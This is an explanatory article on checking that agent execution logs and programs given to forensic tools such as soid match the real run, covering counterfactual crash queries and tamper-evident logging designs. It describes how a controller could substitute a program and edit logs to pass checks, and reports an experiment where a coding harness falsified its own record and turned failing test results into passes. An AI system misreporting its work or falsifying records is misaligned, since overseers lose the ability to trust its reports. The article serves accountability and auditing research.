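# Verifying that execution logs match what a deployed agent program did

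## How forensic tools question an agent program

When an automated agent causes harm, investigators usually have the software that made the decision and a stored record of what that software did. Forensic tools analyse the two together to find out why the agent acted as it did. Their findings apply to the real event only if the record is accurate and the software being examined is the software that ran. Engineers and cryptographers have developed ways to help establish this, including logs that reveal later edits, hardware that reports which program it has loaded, and mathematical proofs that an output came from a particular program.

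The forensic tool soid, short for "SMT-based Oracle for Investigating Decisions", openly depends on the condition. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a counterpart to questioning a witness. After a crash between human drivers, lawyers ask the drivers what they saw and what they meant to do. A program cannot testify, but a computer can translate it into logical formulas and reason about them. The stated aim is to "put the agent on the stand". An investigator asks what the agent did and what it would have done in different circumstances, and gets an answer backed by a proof.

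The answers matter legally because courts treat deliberate harm more severely than careless harm, and careless harm more severely than an accident. Judson and colleagues quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who observed that even a dog knows the difference between being stumbled over and being kicked. They leave aside whether software can have intentions. They need only establish whether a program's decisions, across many situations, fit the pattern of purposeful harm. If the decisions fit, a court can hold someone responsible for releasing the program.

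The agent program is all the software that turns an agent's inputs into decisions, including any learned model and the code around it. Its state is the set of values its variables hold at a given step of a run. The execution trace is the sequence of states in one run, including inputs, internal values and decisions. The log is the stored record from which an investigator recovers the trace, and it can differ from the trace itself. The controller is the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it, such as a manufacturer or an owner. The investigator is someone who was not present at the run and examines it afterwards, in soid's case most likely a lawyer or regulator with engineers to help.

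### From a log entry to a question

Soid sorts a program's variables into three groups. Environment variables hold inputs that come from outside the program and that it never sets itself, such as the position and turn signal of another car. State variables hold information the program has kept from earlier steps. Decision variables hold what the program computes, such as whether to move.

An inquiry begins with the log. The investigator looks for the critical moment, the step at which the agent took the decision that led to the harm, and writes down the program's inputs at that moment as equations joined by "and" (∧ in logical notation). For a car crash, part of the list might read:

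agent1_pos_x = 1.376 ∧ … ∧ agent1_signal = RIGHT ∧ …

Here agent1 is the other car. The complete list, φ, describes exactly one situation, the one in the log.

To ask about another situation, the investigator edits the list. Changing 1.376 to 1.250 moves the other car, and replacing the equation with a range, 1.0 ≤ agent1_pos_x ≤ 1.5, covers every position in that interval. Situations that did not occur but that the investigator wants to reason about are called counterfactuals. Soid excludes the logged situation from those the edited list describes, so that the real event cannot determine the answer to a question about the alternatives.

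Two restrictions keep the counterfactuals close to the event. First, everything before the critical moment stays as it was, and the investigator changes the inputs at that moment directly instead of replaying the past. Second, the environment stays fixed after that moment while the program computes its decision. Soid therefore needs no model of traffic or physics, but it can show only what the program would have decided, not what would then have happened on the road. The investigator also limits the number of steps the decision may take, which guarantees that the analysis ends.

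Next the tool works out what the program can do in the situations that φ allows. It uses symbolic execution, which leaves some inputs as unknowns, like the letters in algebra, and follows every path through the code that some value of the unknowns could trigger. An ordinary run, with particular values, follows only one path. At each branch, symbolic execution checks which sides are possible given the conditions so far and explores each possible side. Each path produces a formula for the conditions for taking it and the results at its end. For example, suppose a simple program makes a car move if the other car signals right and stay otherwise. With the signal unknown, symbolic execution finds two paths, "signal = RIGHT and move = 1" and "signal ≠ RIGHT and move = 0".

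Soid uses KLEE-Float, a symbolic execution engine for C programs, for this work and joins the resulting path formulas with "or" into one formula, Π. Because the analysis covers the whole program as it runs, it could detect a unit-conversion error in a health-risk example whose learned model was itself sound. φ constrains the search from the start, so the engine never explores paths that matter only in unrelated situations.

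The last component is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. It takes a logical formula about numbers or other data and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Soid uses the Z3 solver on formulas about floating-point numbers and strings of bits. Computers store numbers in these forms, so the analysis includes the effects of rounding.

The investigator names a behaviour, β, for instance "move = 1", and chooses among three kinds of question:

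- "Did the agent do this?" Here φ is the exact logged situation, and the solver checks whether (φ ∧ Π) → β always holds, in other words whether the behaviour follows from the logged inputs and the program.
- "Would it have done this?" The solver runs the same check over a family of counterfactuals. The answer is yes only if the behaviour follows in every one of them.
- "Might it have done this?" The solver looks for at least one member of the family in which φ, Π and β are all true.

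When a "might" question succeeds or a "would" question fails, the solver returns a concrete situation as evidence. For example, if the investigator asks whether the toy program would move under every signal, the solver could answer no and give "signal = LEFT" as a counterexample. The investigator adds each result to a list of proven facts and uses it to frame the next question. The investigator stops when the program's behavior is clear enough, but a human still has to judge culpability.

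The person asking needs to see little of this logic. In *soid*, their 2024 paper on the software, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues present a web interface for investigating car crashes. The investigator picks the critical moment with a slider, sets the counterfactual from drop-down menus, starts the solver and reads the answer.

### Three cars, one crash

The main demonstration is a collision at a crossroads in a driving simulator, Gym-Duckietown. The blue car, which is under investigation, reaches the junction while a red car with the right of way is signalling a right turn. The blue car drives into the junction, the red car goes straight on instead of turning, and the two collide. The blue car is at fault because it lacked the right of way, but how severely to judge it depends on why it moved.

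The researchers built three versions of the blue car. All three run the same C code but call different decision models, trained by Q-learning, a method in which a program learns from numerical rewards which actions earn the most reward in each situation. The standard car's training penalised crashes heavily, rewarded speed, and did not penalise moving without the right of way when it was safe. The impatient car received 2,000 points for finishing its route and lost none for a collision. The pathological car, which might suit someone who stages crashes to defraud insurers, received 500 points for a collision and only 50 for finishing.

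All three enter the junction and crash, though a fourth, "defensive" model in the web interface does not. The investigator therefore cannot tell the three apart by what they did, and a verbal explanation might not help either. Judson and colleagues point out that the same explanation would fit both the standard and the pathological car: moving straight would probably not cause a crash, and so would bring the car closer to its goal.

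Two counterfactual questions are better at telling the standard, impatient and pathological cars apart. The first is whether a different turn signal could have led the blue car to stay where it was. The second is whether the blue car would have waited if it had arrived before the red car and the red car had not been signalling a turn. The standard car drives carefully and relies on the indicator, so it would have stopped without it, but it has no reason to wait at an empty junction. Its expected answers are (yes, no). The impatient car cares only about speed and goes in both cases, so its expected answers are (no, no). The pathological car is looking for a collision, so it ignores the signal but waits in the second case to bait the red car into passing in front. Its expected answers are (no, yes).

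The measured queries differ slightly from these questions. The times are totals, averaged over ten runs on a workstation with a 2.3 GHz Intel Xeon processor.

| Query | Feasible paths | Standard | Impatient | Pathological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car decide to move? | 1 | yes, 4.2 s | yes, 4.2 s | yes, 4.2 s |
| Might it have stayed still, with any turn signal on the other car? | 3 | yes, 7.8 s | no, 7.7 s | no, 7.7 s |
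| Might it have stayed still, with the other car anywhere from 1.0 to 1.5 and any turn signal? | 19 | yes, 195.2 s | no, 138.5 s | yes, 279.5 s |

The position query is used to ask about waiting, but it also leaves the turn signal free, and under those looser conditions the standard car sometimes stays still too. Its answers are therefore (yes, yes) instead of the predicted (yes, no). The identification still works because the three pairs of answers still differ. The standard car's "yes" to the position query adds no new information, because that query also covers the logged position with other signals, where the turn-signal query had already found a case in which the car stops. The pathological car's "yes" is more informative. That car moves at the logged position whatever the signal, so only a different position can make it stay still. The investigator decides whether to call that baiting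 after looking at the situation the solver returns.

The time a query takes depends mostly on how many details the investigator leaves unspecified. A question about the logged event involves one path and takes four seconds, nearly all of it in symbolic execution, with the solver needing about four thousandths of a second. Letting the turn signal take any value raises the total to about eight seconds. Asking about a range of positions takes between 138 and 280 seconds, again mostly in symbolic execution, because the engine must follow 19 paths and handle floating-point numbers along each. Judson and colleagues concede that this may be a significant limitation in practice, since it is natural to ask about ranges of decimal values in a machine-learned system. Irrelevant detail adds less time. With a third car outside the junction, the turn-signal query still had three paths and took about 16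 seconds.

They also report that "would" and "might" versions of a question take nearly the same time, which is useful because proving something about every case is often the harder task in program verification. This holds closely for the turn signal but loosely at best for the position range, where "would it always move?" took 166 seconds for the pathological car and "might it ever not move?" took 280.

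These programs are small. Judson and colleagues left support for deep neural networks to future work, so the published tool can't handle agents built on large language models. If the method were extended to them, it would still depend on having a true log and the right program.

### The assumption about log and program

Judson and colleagues assume that both the trace and the program soid analyzes "correspond to the real-world execution". They write that techniques for accountable logging and verifiable computation can bolster confidence in this assumption. The same techniques can add confidence that the program paths under analysis are the ones in real use, and that no defeat device (software that detects a test and behaves differently during it) is manipulating them. The conference version, *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2024), keeps the wording. The description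 of the software is briefer and assumes that some mechanism guarantees the authenticity of the trace.

None of these papers builds such a mechanism. The experiments did not need one, because the researchers trained the cars, ran the simulator that generated the log files, and gave soid the program themselves. The results are good evidence that the questions can distinguish three known programs, but they do not show how an investigation would go when the log and the program come from someone with an interest in the outcome.

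Soid also assumes that the program is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs and internal state always produce the same decision, so a question about the logged event has one answer. If a program draws random numbers as it runs and the log does not record them, the logged inputs may be compatible with both moving and staying. In that case, an investigator cannot tell from the program alone whether it decided to move. Judson and colleagues mention research on symbolic execution for randomised programs as a possible way to extend their method.

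The solver proves that a particular decision follows if the program and list of inputs are as given. The theorem behind the tool states that the solver's formula is valid exactly when the trace has the property in question, and its proof assumes that Π represents exactly what the given program can do within the step limit. Because the inputs and the program are premises, the proof does not show whether they came from the car on the road. The 2023 paper says that a formal method is in one sense a better witness than a person, because "while the human can lie, the car cannot", but Soid gets its program from the controller, the party that answers for the harm. In many cases, the controller's own systems will also have written the log.

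In the three-car example, this could go wrong if the controller of the pathological car hands over the standard car's program with a genuine log. The investigator first asks whether the car decided to move. All three programs move on those inputs, so the solver confirms it in about four seconds. The solver then returns "yes" to the turn-signal question, and the investigator concludes that a reasonably careful car trusted a misleading indicator. Each step of the reasoning is correct, but the conclusion describes the standard car, which was not at the junction.

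A false log can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the impatient car hit a car that was not signalling, and someone later changed the log entry to RIGHT. The impatient program moves under every signal, so the edited log is consistent with it. The turn-signal question would still reveal that the program ignores indicators, but the other driver would now seem to have given a false signal. A careless forgery is easier to catch. If the edited log shows the standard car moving under a signal at which its program stays still, the question about the logged event reveals the contradiction. Agreement between log and program is weaker evidence than a contradiction, because a forger who has the program can check for agreement in advance.

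*Program Actions as Actual Causes*, an earlier paper by Datta, Garg and colleagues, rests on the same assumption as Soid. It sets out a method for finding which steps of which programs caused a security breach. In its example, an intruder gets a user's password because three notaries, services that vouch for a server's encryption key, all vouch for the intruder's key instead. The user's program accepts the key that most notaries vouch for, so two false notaries are enough, and the method returns three alternative causes, each with a different pair of notaries. The method first cuts the log down to a minimal opening part that always leads to the breach, then replaces individual steps with empty ones to see which steps the breach can happen without.

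Datta and colleagues argue that the log alone cannot justify holding anyone accountable, because finding a cause means examining runs that did not happen, and those can be derived only from the programs. They define the log as the run's own sequence of steps, so a log cannot be false in their theory. They acknowledge that in practice a malicious party's program may be unavailable, and that an investigator may have evidence of only some of its actions.

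The soid papers name two remedies, accountable logging and verifiable computation, which address different parts of the problem. In accountable logging, the parties to an exchange hold evidence about each other, so that an investigator can trace a false or missing entry to the party responsible. In verifiable computation, one party proves that an output follows from a given program and input, and checking the proof takes less computation than running the program again. Much of this work builds on three cryptographic tools.

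A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and if the function is secure, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. Someone who saved a log's hash last month can therefore check whether today's file is identical without having kept a copy of the log.

A digital signature links a message to the holder of a private key. The signer uses the private key to compute the signature from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly this message, but it doesn't show that the message is true.

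A commitment lets someone fix a value now and reveal it later. A simple way to make one is to publish a hash of the value combined with a long random string. Outsiders learn nothing useful about the value until both are disclosed, and the person who published the hash cannot substitute a different value. A controller's developer could publish a commitment to its program before deployment, then reveal the program and the random string to a court after a crash, without showing competitors the code in the meantime.

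Hashes, signatures and commitments protect data only after someone applies them. If a sensor fault or code written to falsify the log has already entered a wrong value, the controller can still hash, sign and commit to it as it would a correct one.

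## The separate claims inside the assumption

Judson and colleagues' one-sentence assumption about the log and the program contains several claims. Each can be false while the others are true, and each needs its own evidence.

Let A be the deployed program and B the program the investigator examines. At the critical moment, A receives inputs i, which include anything it has kept from earlier steps, and the run produces decision d. The actual situation on the road at that moment is w. L₀ is the log as the logging code first wrote it, and L is the log the investigator receives. The entry in L for the critical moment contains inputs i′ and decision d′, which may differ from i and d. A(i) is the decision A computes from i.

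| Claim | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Integrity | L = L₀: nobody has changed, removed or added an entry since the logging code finished writing |
| Truth at writing | Every entry in L₀ matches the run, so the entry for the critical moment contained i and d |
| Completeness | Every relevant event in the run has an entry in L₀ |
| Program identity | B = A |
| Execution correctness | d′ = A(i′): the deployed program computes the logged decision from the logged inputs |
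| Input truth | i describes w correctly |
| Deployment relevance | The paths through B on which a finding rests are paths the program takes in real use |

### How each claim can fail alone

Suppose the impatient car enters the junction while the other car is not signalling, and a week later someone changes the logged signal from NONE to RIGHT. Integrity fails, although the original entry was true. Execution correctness still holds, because the impatient program moves under either signal. If instead the logging code writes RIGHT by mistake and nobody changes the file afterwards, integrity holds but truth at writing fails. The investigator reads the same wrong entry in both cases, but a method that detects later changes can reveal the error only in the first case.

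Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) produced this situation in *Hearsay* by making aider, a coding harness, falsify its own record in 28 runs. In 14 it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The harness also protected the record with a hash chain, in which each entry depends on a hash of the one before it. The chain verified on all 28 records because nobody had altered them after the harness wrote them.

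The missing replies are failures of completeness, which can occur even when every entry is true. A car's log might describe the moment of entry correctly but omit a collision warning from half a second earlier. Financial auditors have long separated false entries from missing ones, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) applies the distinction to software agents. "Occurrence" means that the recorded events happened, and "completeness" means that every event has a record. To test completeness, an auditor starts from independent evidence of events and looks for the matching entries, because the existing entries can't show that another is missing.

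*ADLP* (Yoon and Shao, 2019) makes similar distinctions for messages between the software components of an autonomous vehicle. Its protocol aims for unforgeability (every logged message was sent), completeness (sender and receiver both report each message) and correctness (both reports match the message). Unforgeability and correctness together correspond to truth at writing. The paper assumes that some other mechanism protects the stored log. It does not try to verify how each component processes its data, so a log that met all three definitions would still not establish the claims about the program.

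The program an investigator examines can differ from the one that ran, even if no one is dishonest. For example, a manufacturer might update its cars' software after a crash and give the investigator the current version. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, point out that a counterfactual has to use the model as it was when it made the decision. If models change over time, the data controller must compute the counterfactuals immediately or save the model's state for later. For a language-model agent, more than the learned model has to match. Zhao and colleagues also compare the versions of an agent's tool descriptions and of controls such as approval steps when they test whether the deployed agent is the documented one.

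Execution correctness can fail even when the log is accurate and the right program is running. For example, a standard car's program might compute "stay" before a memory fault flips the stored value to "move". The car then enters the junction, and the log accurately records "move". An investigator who searched the program for the reason the car moved would be trying to explain a decision the program never computed.

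Deployment relevance mainly affects counterfactual questions. If the log is true and the program is the right one, the program took the logged event's path on the road. But suppose the program drives impatiently when it has a satellite positioning signal and carefully when it has none, as in a laboratory. If an investigator builds a test situation from scratch and leaves the signal out, soid would correctly prove that the car waits, but along a path the program never takes in traffic. Soid's usual procedure gives some protection because the investigator edits the logged inputs, and any input left unedited keeps its value from the road. The protection fails if the edit changes the input that the program uses to detect a test.

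### Running the program on the logged inputs

An obvious way to test the log and program together is to run B on the logged inputs and check whether it produces the logged decision, that is, whether B(i′) = d′. Soid already does this when it analyzes a question about the logged event. Judson and colleagues note that when every input has a fixed value, the analysis is equivalent to running the program normally.

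If the program is deterministic and the investigator's computer reproduces its arithmetic, the check must succeed whenever program identity (B = A) and execution correctness (A(i′) = d′) both hold. A failure therefore proves that at least one of the two claims is false. A success proves neither claim, because B(i′) = d′ involves only what the investigator has received, and not the deployed program, the real inputs or the road.

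The impatient car shows how a controller could exploit this. It entered the junction although the other car was not signalling, and its controller would like the court to examine a more careful program. Assume that the standard program stays still when it sees no signal. (The published experiment found that at least one signal other than RIGHT keeps it still.) The controller can hand over a true or an edited log, with the real program or the substitute:

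| Log | Program handed over | Logged signal | Program computes | Logged decision | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Impatient (real) | NONE | move | move | passes |
| True | Standard (substitute) | NONE | stay | move | fails |
| Edited | Impatient (real) | RIGHT | move | move | passes |
| Edited | Standard (substitute) | RIGHT | move | move | passes |

The controller first tries the standard program with the true log. The check fails because the standard program stays still under those inputs, but the log records a decision to move. The controller then changes the logged signal to RIGHT, and the check passes.

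The investigator has the same combination of program and signal that Judson and colleagues used for their standard car, and Soid gives the same answers, including that a different signal could have kept the car still. From those answers, the investigator would call the car "reasonable", the researchers' label for careful driving. But the real car ignored signals, and the other driver, who never signalled, appears to have misled it.

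Soid's result is correct here, because the check can establish only that the log and the program agree, and they do. If a substitute program would make the logged decision on some set of inputs, a log containing those inputs will pass. The controller can find such inputs by using soid to check whether the standard program might move under any signal, then copy the solver's example into the log.

A longer log is harder to edit by hand because positions and speeds have to change smoothly from one entry to the next. The controller can avoid that work by running the substitute program in a simulator and keeping the resulting log, where every decision matches that program. The simulated log would still have to fit evidence the controller does not hold, such as a traffic camera's recording or the other car's log.

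Securing only the log still allows a substitute program that makes the logged decision on the true inputs, and securing only the program still allows edits to inputs the program ignores, as in the third row of the table.

### What the program received and what was there

Truth at writing means that the log matches the program's inputs. Input truth means that those inputs match the world, and soid can work without it. Judson and colleagues describe the log as capturing "the state of the world as the agent perceived it". If a reflection makes the standard car's camera report a right-turn signal that is not there, RIGHT is the correct log entry. The program did move because of that input, and soid's finding about it is valid. But the other driver did nothing misleading, so the blame shifts towards the camera, its supplier or the controller that relied on it.

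A traffic video showing an unlit indicator would prove that the log doesn't match what happened on the road, but it would not show why. A later edit, a logging error and a misread camera image would all leave the same entry, and only in the last case did the program receive RIGHT.

Judson and colleagues give a second crash example, in which an autonomous car receives false input. A pedestrian crosses against the signal while a turning truck hides them from the car. An automated intersection manager, a roadside system that sends warnings to cars, misclassifies the pedestrian as a cyclist and warns the car about a cyclist. The car's own sensors later identify the pedestrian correctly, but too late to avoid the collision.

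The investigator asks four questions:

- Did the warning lead the car to brake?
- Would a warning about a pedestrian have made it brake, or brake harder?
- Did seeing the pedestrian make it brake, or brake harder?
- Would it have braked less sharply if its own sensors had also reported a cyclist?

The answers (yes, yes, yes, no) count heavily against the intersection manager, because the car behaved as if it had braked enough for a faster-moving cyclist. The answers (no, no, yes, no) point to the car as the only automated system at fault, since the false warning made little difference to it. The investigator can tell these cases apart only if the log preserves the false word "cyclist". Correcting it to "pedestrian" would make the log match the world more closely but destroy the evidence of what information the car had.

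Whether an error counts as a false input also depends on what the investigator treats as part of the program. Researchers at UC Irvine (2025) showed that coloured stickers on road signs can make a vehicle's sign-recognition system miss a real sign or detect one that does not exist. If the program starts after sign recognition, it has received a false input, but if it includes sign recognition, its input is an accurate picture of a sign with stickers on it and the error lies inside the program.

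The same ambiguity affects language-model agents. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues added code that changed a failing software test result to a passing one before it reached the model or the record, so both received the same false result. The record was true as an account of what the model received, although that input was false. But the harness is part of the agent program. If the added code counts as part of the harness, the program's real input was the failing result, and the record was false when the harness wrote it. An investigator should therefore define the program's boundary before deciding which claim has failed.

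### Falsification and ordinary loss

Not every false or missing entry comes from someone with something to hide. *A Distributed 'Black Box' Audit Trail Design Specification* (2020), a proposal for vehicle logging, notes that vehicle data is open to both intentional and incidental interference. The same claim can fail either way:

| Problem | By accident | On purpose | Claims at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
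| Missing entry | A busy logger drops it, or a storage fault destroys it | Someone suppresses or deletes it | Completeness if the logger never wrote it, integrity if it disappeared later |
| Wrong value | The logger rounds a number | Someone substitutes a convenient value | Truth at writing, or integrity if the change came later; sometimes execution correctness |
| Wrong program | An archive supplies another version | The controller supplies a substitute | Program identity |
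| Wrong time | Two clocks drift apart | A component reports a false time | Truth at writing; sometimes execution correctness |

Dropped entries are hard to avoid in a vehicle. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), an analysis of how to govern autonomous vehicles, explains that logging uses computing resources the vehicle also needs for driving, so heavy logging can degrade its performance. Without better logging technology, manufacturers will struggle to guarantee that their logs capture every detail of an anomaly. The analysis calls for specific logging standards before accidents happen. Software agents lose entries too. Dai and colleagues found that the coding harness SWE-agent, run as released, omitted some of the model's tool calls from its records.

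If a value is close to a decision threshold, rounding it in the log can make the program decide differently when it is rerun. Suppose a car moves only when the other car's position is above 1.3762. The actual position is 1.3764, so the car moves, but the log keeps three decimal places and stores 1.376. When the investigator runs the right program on the logged value, the car stays still, so the check fails even though nobody lied.

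Clock errors can attach a decision to the wrong inputs. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels almost three metres in a fifth of a second. If the camera's and decision module's clocks differ by that much, the investigator may match a decision to a scene the program had not yet seen or one the car had already passed. Yoon and Shao also list false timestamps as one way a component might deliberately obscure which message caused which.

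*A Distributed 'Black Box' Audit Trail Design Specification* proposes that vehicles log every software update to reduce mistakes about versions. It also proposes spreading the record across several components, so that it survives if one of them is faulty or attacked.

An honest controller with a rounded log can therefore fail the check that a careful forger passes. A failure is a reason to look for the cause, but it doesn't prove dishonesty. Zhao and colleagues take a similar view of missing records. In one of their constructed examples, company policy requires a person to authorise each external email with an attachment, but the authorisation server's log for the relevant hour was lost in a storage migration. Because the authorisation may have existed, they class the email as undecidable instead of as a violation, and treat the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. This is fair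 to an honest company, but a dishonest one could avoid a finding of violation by deliberately losing the relevant logs.

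## Tamper-evident logs and what they prove

Someone could change an entry in an ordinary log file from NONE to RIGHT a week after the crash without leaving any trace in the file. A tamper-evident log also stores values computed from its entries, so a later edit can produce a mismatch between the entries and those values. It cannot stop anyone from changing or deleting the file.

### A chain of four entries

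The simplest design is a hash chain. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), write each entry's hash as Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ), where H is the hash function, Cᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, Xᵢ is the entry, and ‖ joins the two.

Real hash functions are too laborious to compute by hand, but a toy function shows the mechanism. Give each entry a code number. To get its hash, multiply the previous hash by 7, add the code and keep the remainder after dividing by 101. The chain starts from 0. Suppose the impatient car writes four entries, and someone later changes the signal in entry 2:

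| Entry | Code | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Car approaches junction | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2. Signal NONE, car moves (edited to RIGHT) | 20 (edited to 21) | 24 | 25 |
| 3. Collision | 33 | 100 | 6 |
| 4. Car stops | 47 | 40 | 89 |

If the forger changes only the entry, the check fails at entry 2 because 7 × 15 + 21 = 126, which leaves a remainder of 25, but the stored hash is 24. If the forger replaces the 24 with 25, entry 2 passes but entry 3 fails, because its hash should now be 6 and the log still has 100. The forger has to keep replacing hashes to the end of the log. Once the stored hashes are 15, 25, 6 and 89, every check passes.

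The toy function also allows a shortcut that a secure one would block. Changing entry 3's code from 33 to 26 brings its hash back to 100, so entry 4 needs no repair.

### Checkpoints and missing endings

The forger's finished chain is internally consistent, so an investigator can detect the edit only by knowing that the last hash used to be 40. A checkpoint is a copy of that hash that someone outside the forger's control received before the edit.

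The checkpoint should also include the number of entries. If the forger deletes entries 3 and 4, the remaining hashes, 15 and 24, still form a valid chain, and the collision has disappeared. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) explains that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a shortened log looks like one that was always short. The paper describes the same weakness in its own software, which screens plans for editing human genomes. One administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it, and could shorten the log or rewrite it and recompute the chain. The software accepts an outside checkpoint, but the release does not include a service to hold one.

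Adding a secret key to the hash calculation prevents anyone without the key from forging entries. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that all 500 attempts to tamper with keyed ten-entry logs for language-model agents were detected. The attempts included changing a field, removing a middle entry and forging a hash, but none cut off the end of a log. The result depends on the attacker not having the key, and a controller that runs the logging software would normally have it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out more generally that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator.

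### Keys that change after every entry

An intruder who breaks into the logging machine could also steal the key and rewrite earlier entries. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, prevent this by replacing the key after each entry. Their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the procedure. The logging machine starts with a secret key, A₀, and a trusted machine elsewhere holds a copy. For entry number j, the logging machine does the following:

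1. It encrypts the entry and computes the next hash in the chain, Yⱼ.
2. It uses the current key, Aⱼ, to compute an authentication code for Yⱼ, a short tag that nobody can produce without Aⱼ.
3. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and permanently erases Aⱼ.

The trusted machine can start from A₀, compute every later key and check every tag. An intruder who breaks into the logging machine after entry 100 finds only A₁₀₁ and cannot compute the earlier keys from it, because nobody can feasibly reverse the hash function. To change entry 2 undetected, the intruder would need to make a new tag with A₂, which the logging machine has already erased. An intruder who arrives just before the logging machine erases A₁₀₀ can change entry 100 undetected as well.

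The intruder can still delete entries. To make deletions detectable, the machine ends each log with a closing entry and then erases the last key. A shortened log lacks a valid closing entry, and the intruder cannot forge one at an earlier position without the key for that position. The trusted machine will detect the deletion only when it next receives the log, or when the log does not arrive.

Entries written after the break-in have no protection, because the intruder controls what the machine writes. In an email quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey repeated this caveat, writing that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

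The method therefore suits an honest owner whose machine might be attacked. A dishonest controller could secretly keep A₀, recompute all the keys and rewrite the whole log. Linking logs between machines, as Schneier and Kelsey suggest, makes this harder. Each machine records the other's current chain hash in its own log. If the blue and red cars had exchanged hashes before reaching the junction, the blue car's controller could not rewrite entries from before the exchange without contradicting the red car's log.

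### Short proofs from hash trees

To connect an old entry to a checkpoint in a hash chain, an auditor has to process everything in between. Crosby and Wallach avoid this by arranging the hashes in a tree. For a four-entry log, the calculation is:

- Hash the four entries separately to get a, b, c and d.
- Hash them in pairs: e = H(a ‖ b) and f = H(c ‖ d).
- Hash the results together to get the root: r = H(e ‖ f).

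Changing any entry changes the root, so the root can serve as the checkpoint. An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For entry 2, the controller provides the entry and the hashes a and f. The investigator hashes the entry to get b, combines it with a to get e, combines e with f and compares the result with the root r. The investigator doesn't need to see the other entries, and doubling the length of the log adds only about one hash to the proof.

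A consistency proof shows that a log has grown without changes to its earlier entries. Suppose an auditor saved the root hash e when the log had two entries. When the log has four, the controller provides f, the hash covering the two new entries, and the auditor checks that H(e ‖ f) equals the new root. If it does, the first two entries have not changed.

Crosby and Wallach tested their version on a log of 80 million events. An inclusion proof for a randomly chosen event averaged about 3,100 bytes. A hash chain would have needed 40 million hashes on average for the same proof, or about 800 megabytes. Consistency proofs were between 1,200 and 2,500 bytes, depending on whether the two roots were a couple of events or two million events apart.

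The tree can also prove that search results are complete. If the software that sends events to the log marks some as important, each branch of the tree can record whether it contains a marked event. An auditor who asks for all marked events can then verify that none were left out. For a car, this could show that the controller handed over every collision warning in the log, but not that every warning reached the log.

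None of these proofs stops a controller from keeping two logs. It could show an insurer a log with NONE and a court a log with RIGHT, each with a valid tree. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors exchange the signed roots they have received and demand consistency proofs between them. The controller can't produce such a proof for conflicting logs, and its signatures show that it vouched for both. Alternatively, the controller can publish each root where everyone sees the same one. If the controller knows that nobody will ever check a particular root, it can change the entries behind that root without being caught.

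### Timestamps from outside

An investigator may also distrust whoever holds the checkpoint. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) deals with a timestamping service that might help a client backdate a file. The client sends the service a hash of the file, which keeps the contents private, and receives a signed certificate with the time. Each certificate includes information from the one before it, and the service tells the client who made the next request.

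To backdate a log, the service would have to insert the log's hash into a sequence of certificates that other clients already hold. An investigator can check the sequence by asking the next client for their certificate, then the client after that, for as long as seems necessary. The service could then cheat only by fabricating a sequence of certificates longer than anyone will bother to check.

*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) proposes combining many clients' hashes in a tree and printing its root in a newspaper, since libraries in many places keep copies. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) shows one of Surety's hashes in the New York Times.

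A hash function or signing key may become insecure years after a document is timestamped, perhaps before a case reaches court. Bayer and colleagues propose that the holder renew the evidence by timestamping the document and its old certificate together under a newer method before the old one fails.

A timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain time, but not when somebody created it, because they may have waited any amount of time before submitting it. Haber and Stornetta therefore treat a timestamp as evidence against backdating only.

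### Two recorders for software agents

Two designs from September 2026 apply these methods to software agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records each action in eight fields: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information the agent used, the versions of the code, and any other agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning text, partly because its form varies between models and because providers may forbid logging it.

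The recorder links the events in a hash chain and builds a tree over each batch, typically of 100 events. It combines the tree's root with the previous batch's result and publishes the new result on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Publishing a checkpoint this way is one form of anchoring. The ledger receives only hashes, so the controller still has to keep the events and give them to an investigator.

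Bindschaedler and colleagues added these layers one at a time and tried four kinds of tampering, each at ten positions in a 10,000-event log. The table gives the share detected:

| Tampering | Structured fields only | With hash chain | With hash tree | With public anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
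| Create a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain did not detect edits to the last event or its deletion, because no later event existed to reveal the change. The tree detected both because it had already fixed the hash of every event in the batch. The simulated forger evidently did not recompute the later hashes, or the chain alone would have detected nothing. A controller could recompute both the chain and the tree, so the public anchor is the important protection against a controller. Bindschaedler and colleagues also say that detecting a log cut short after a break-in requires copies on another machine.

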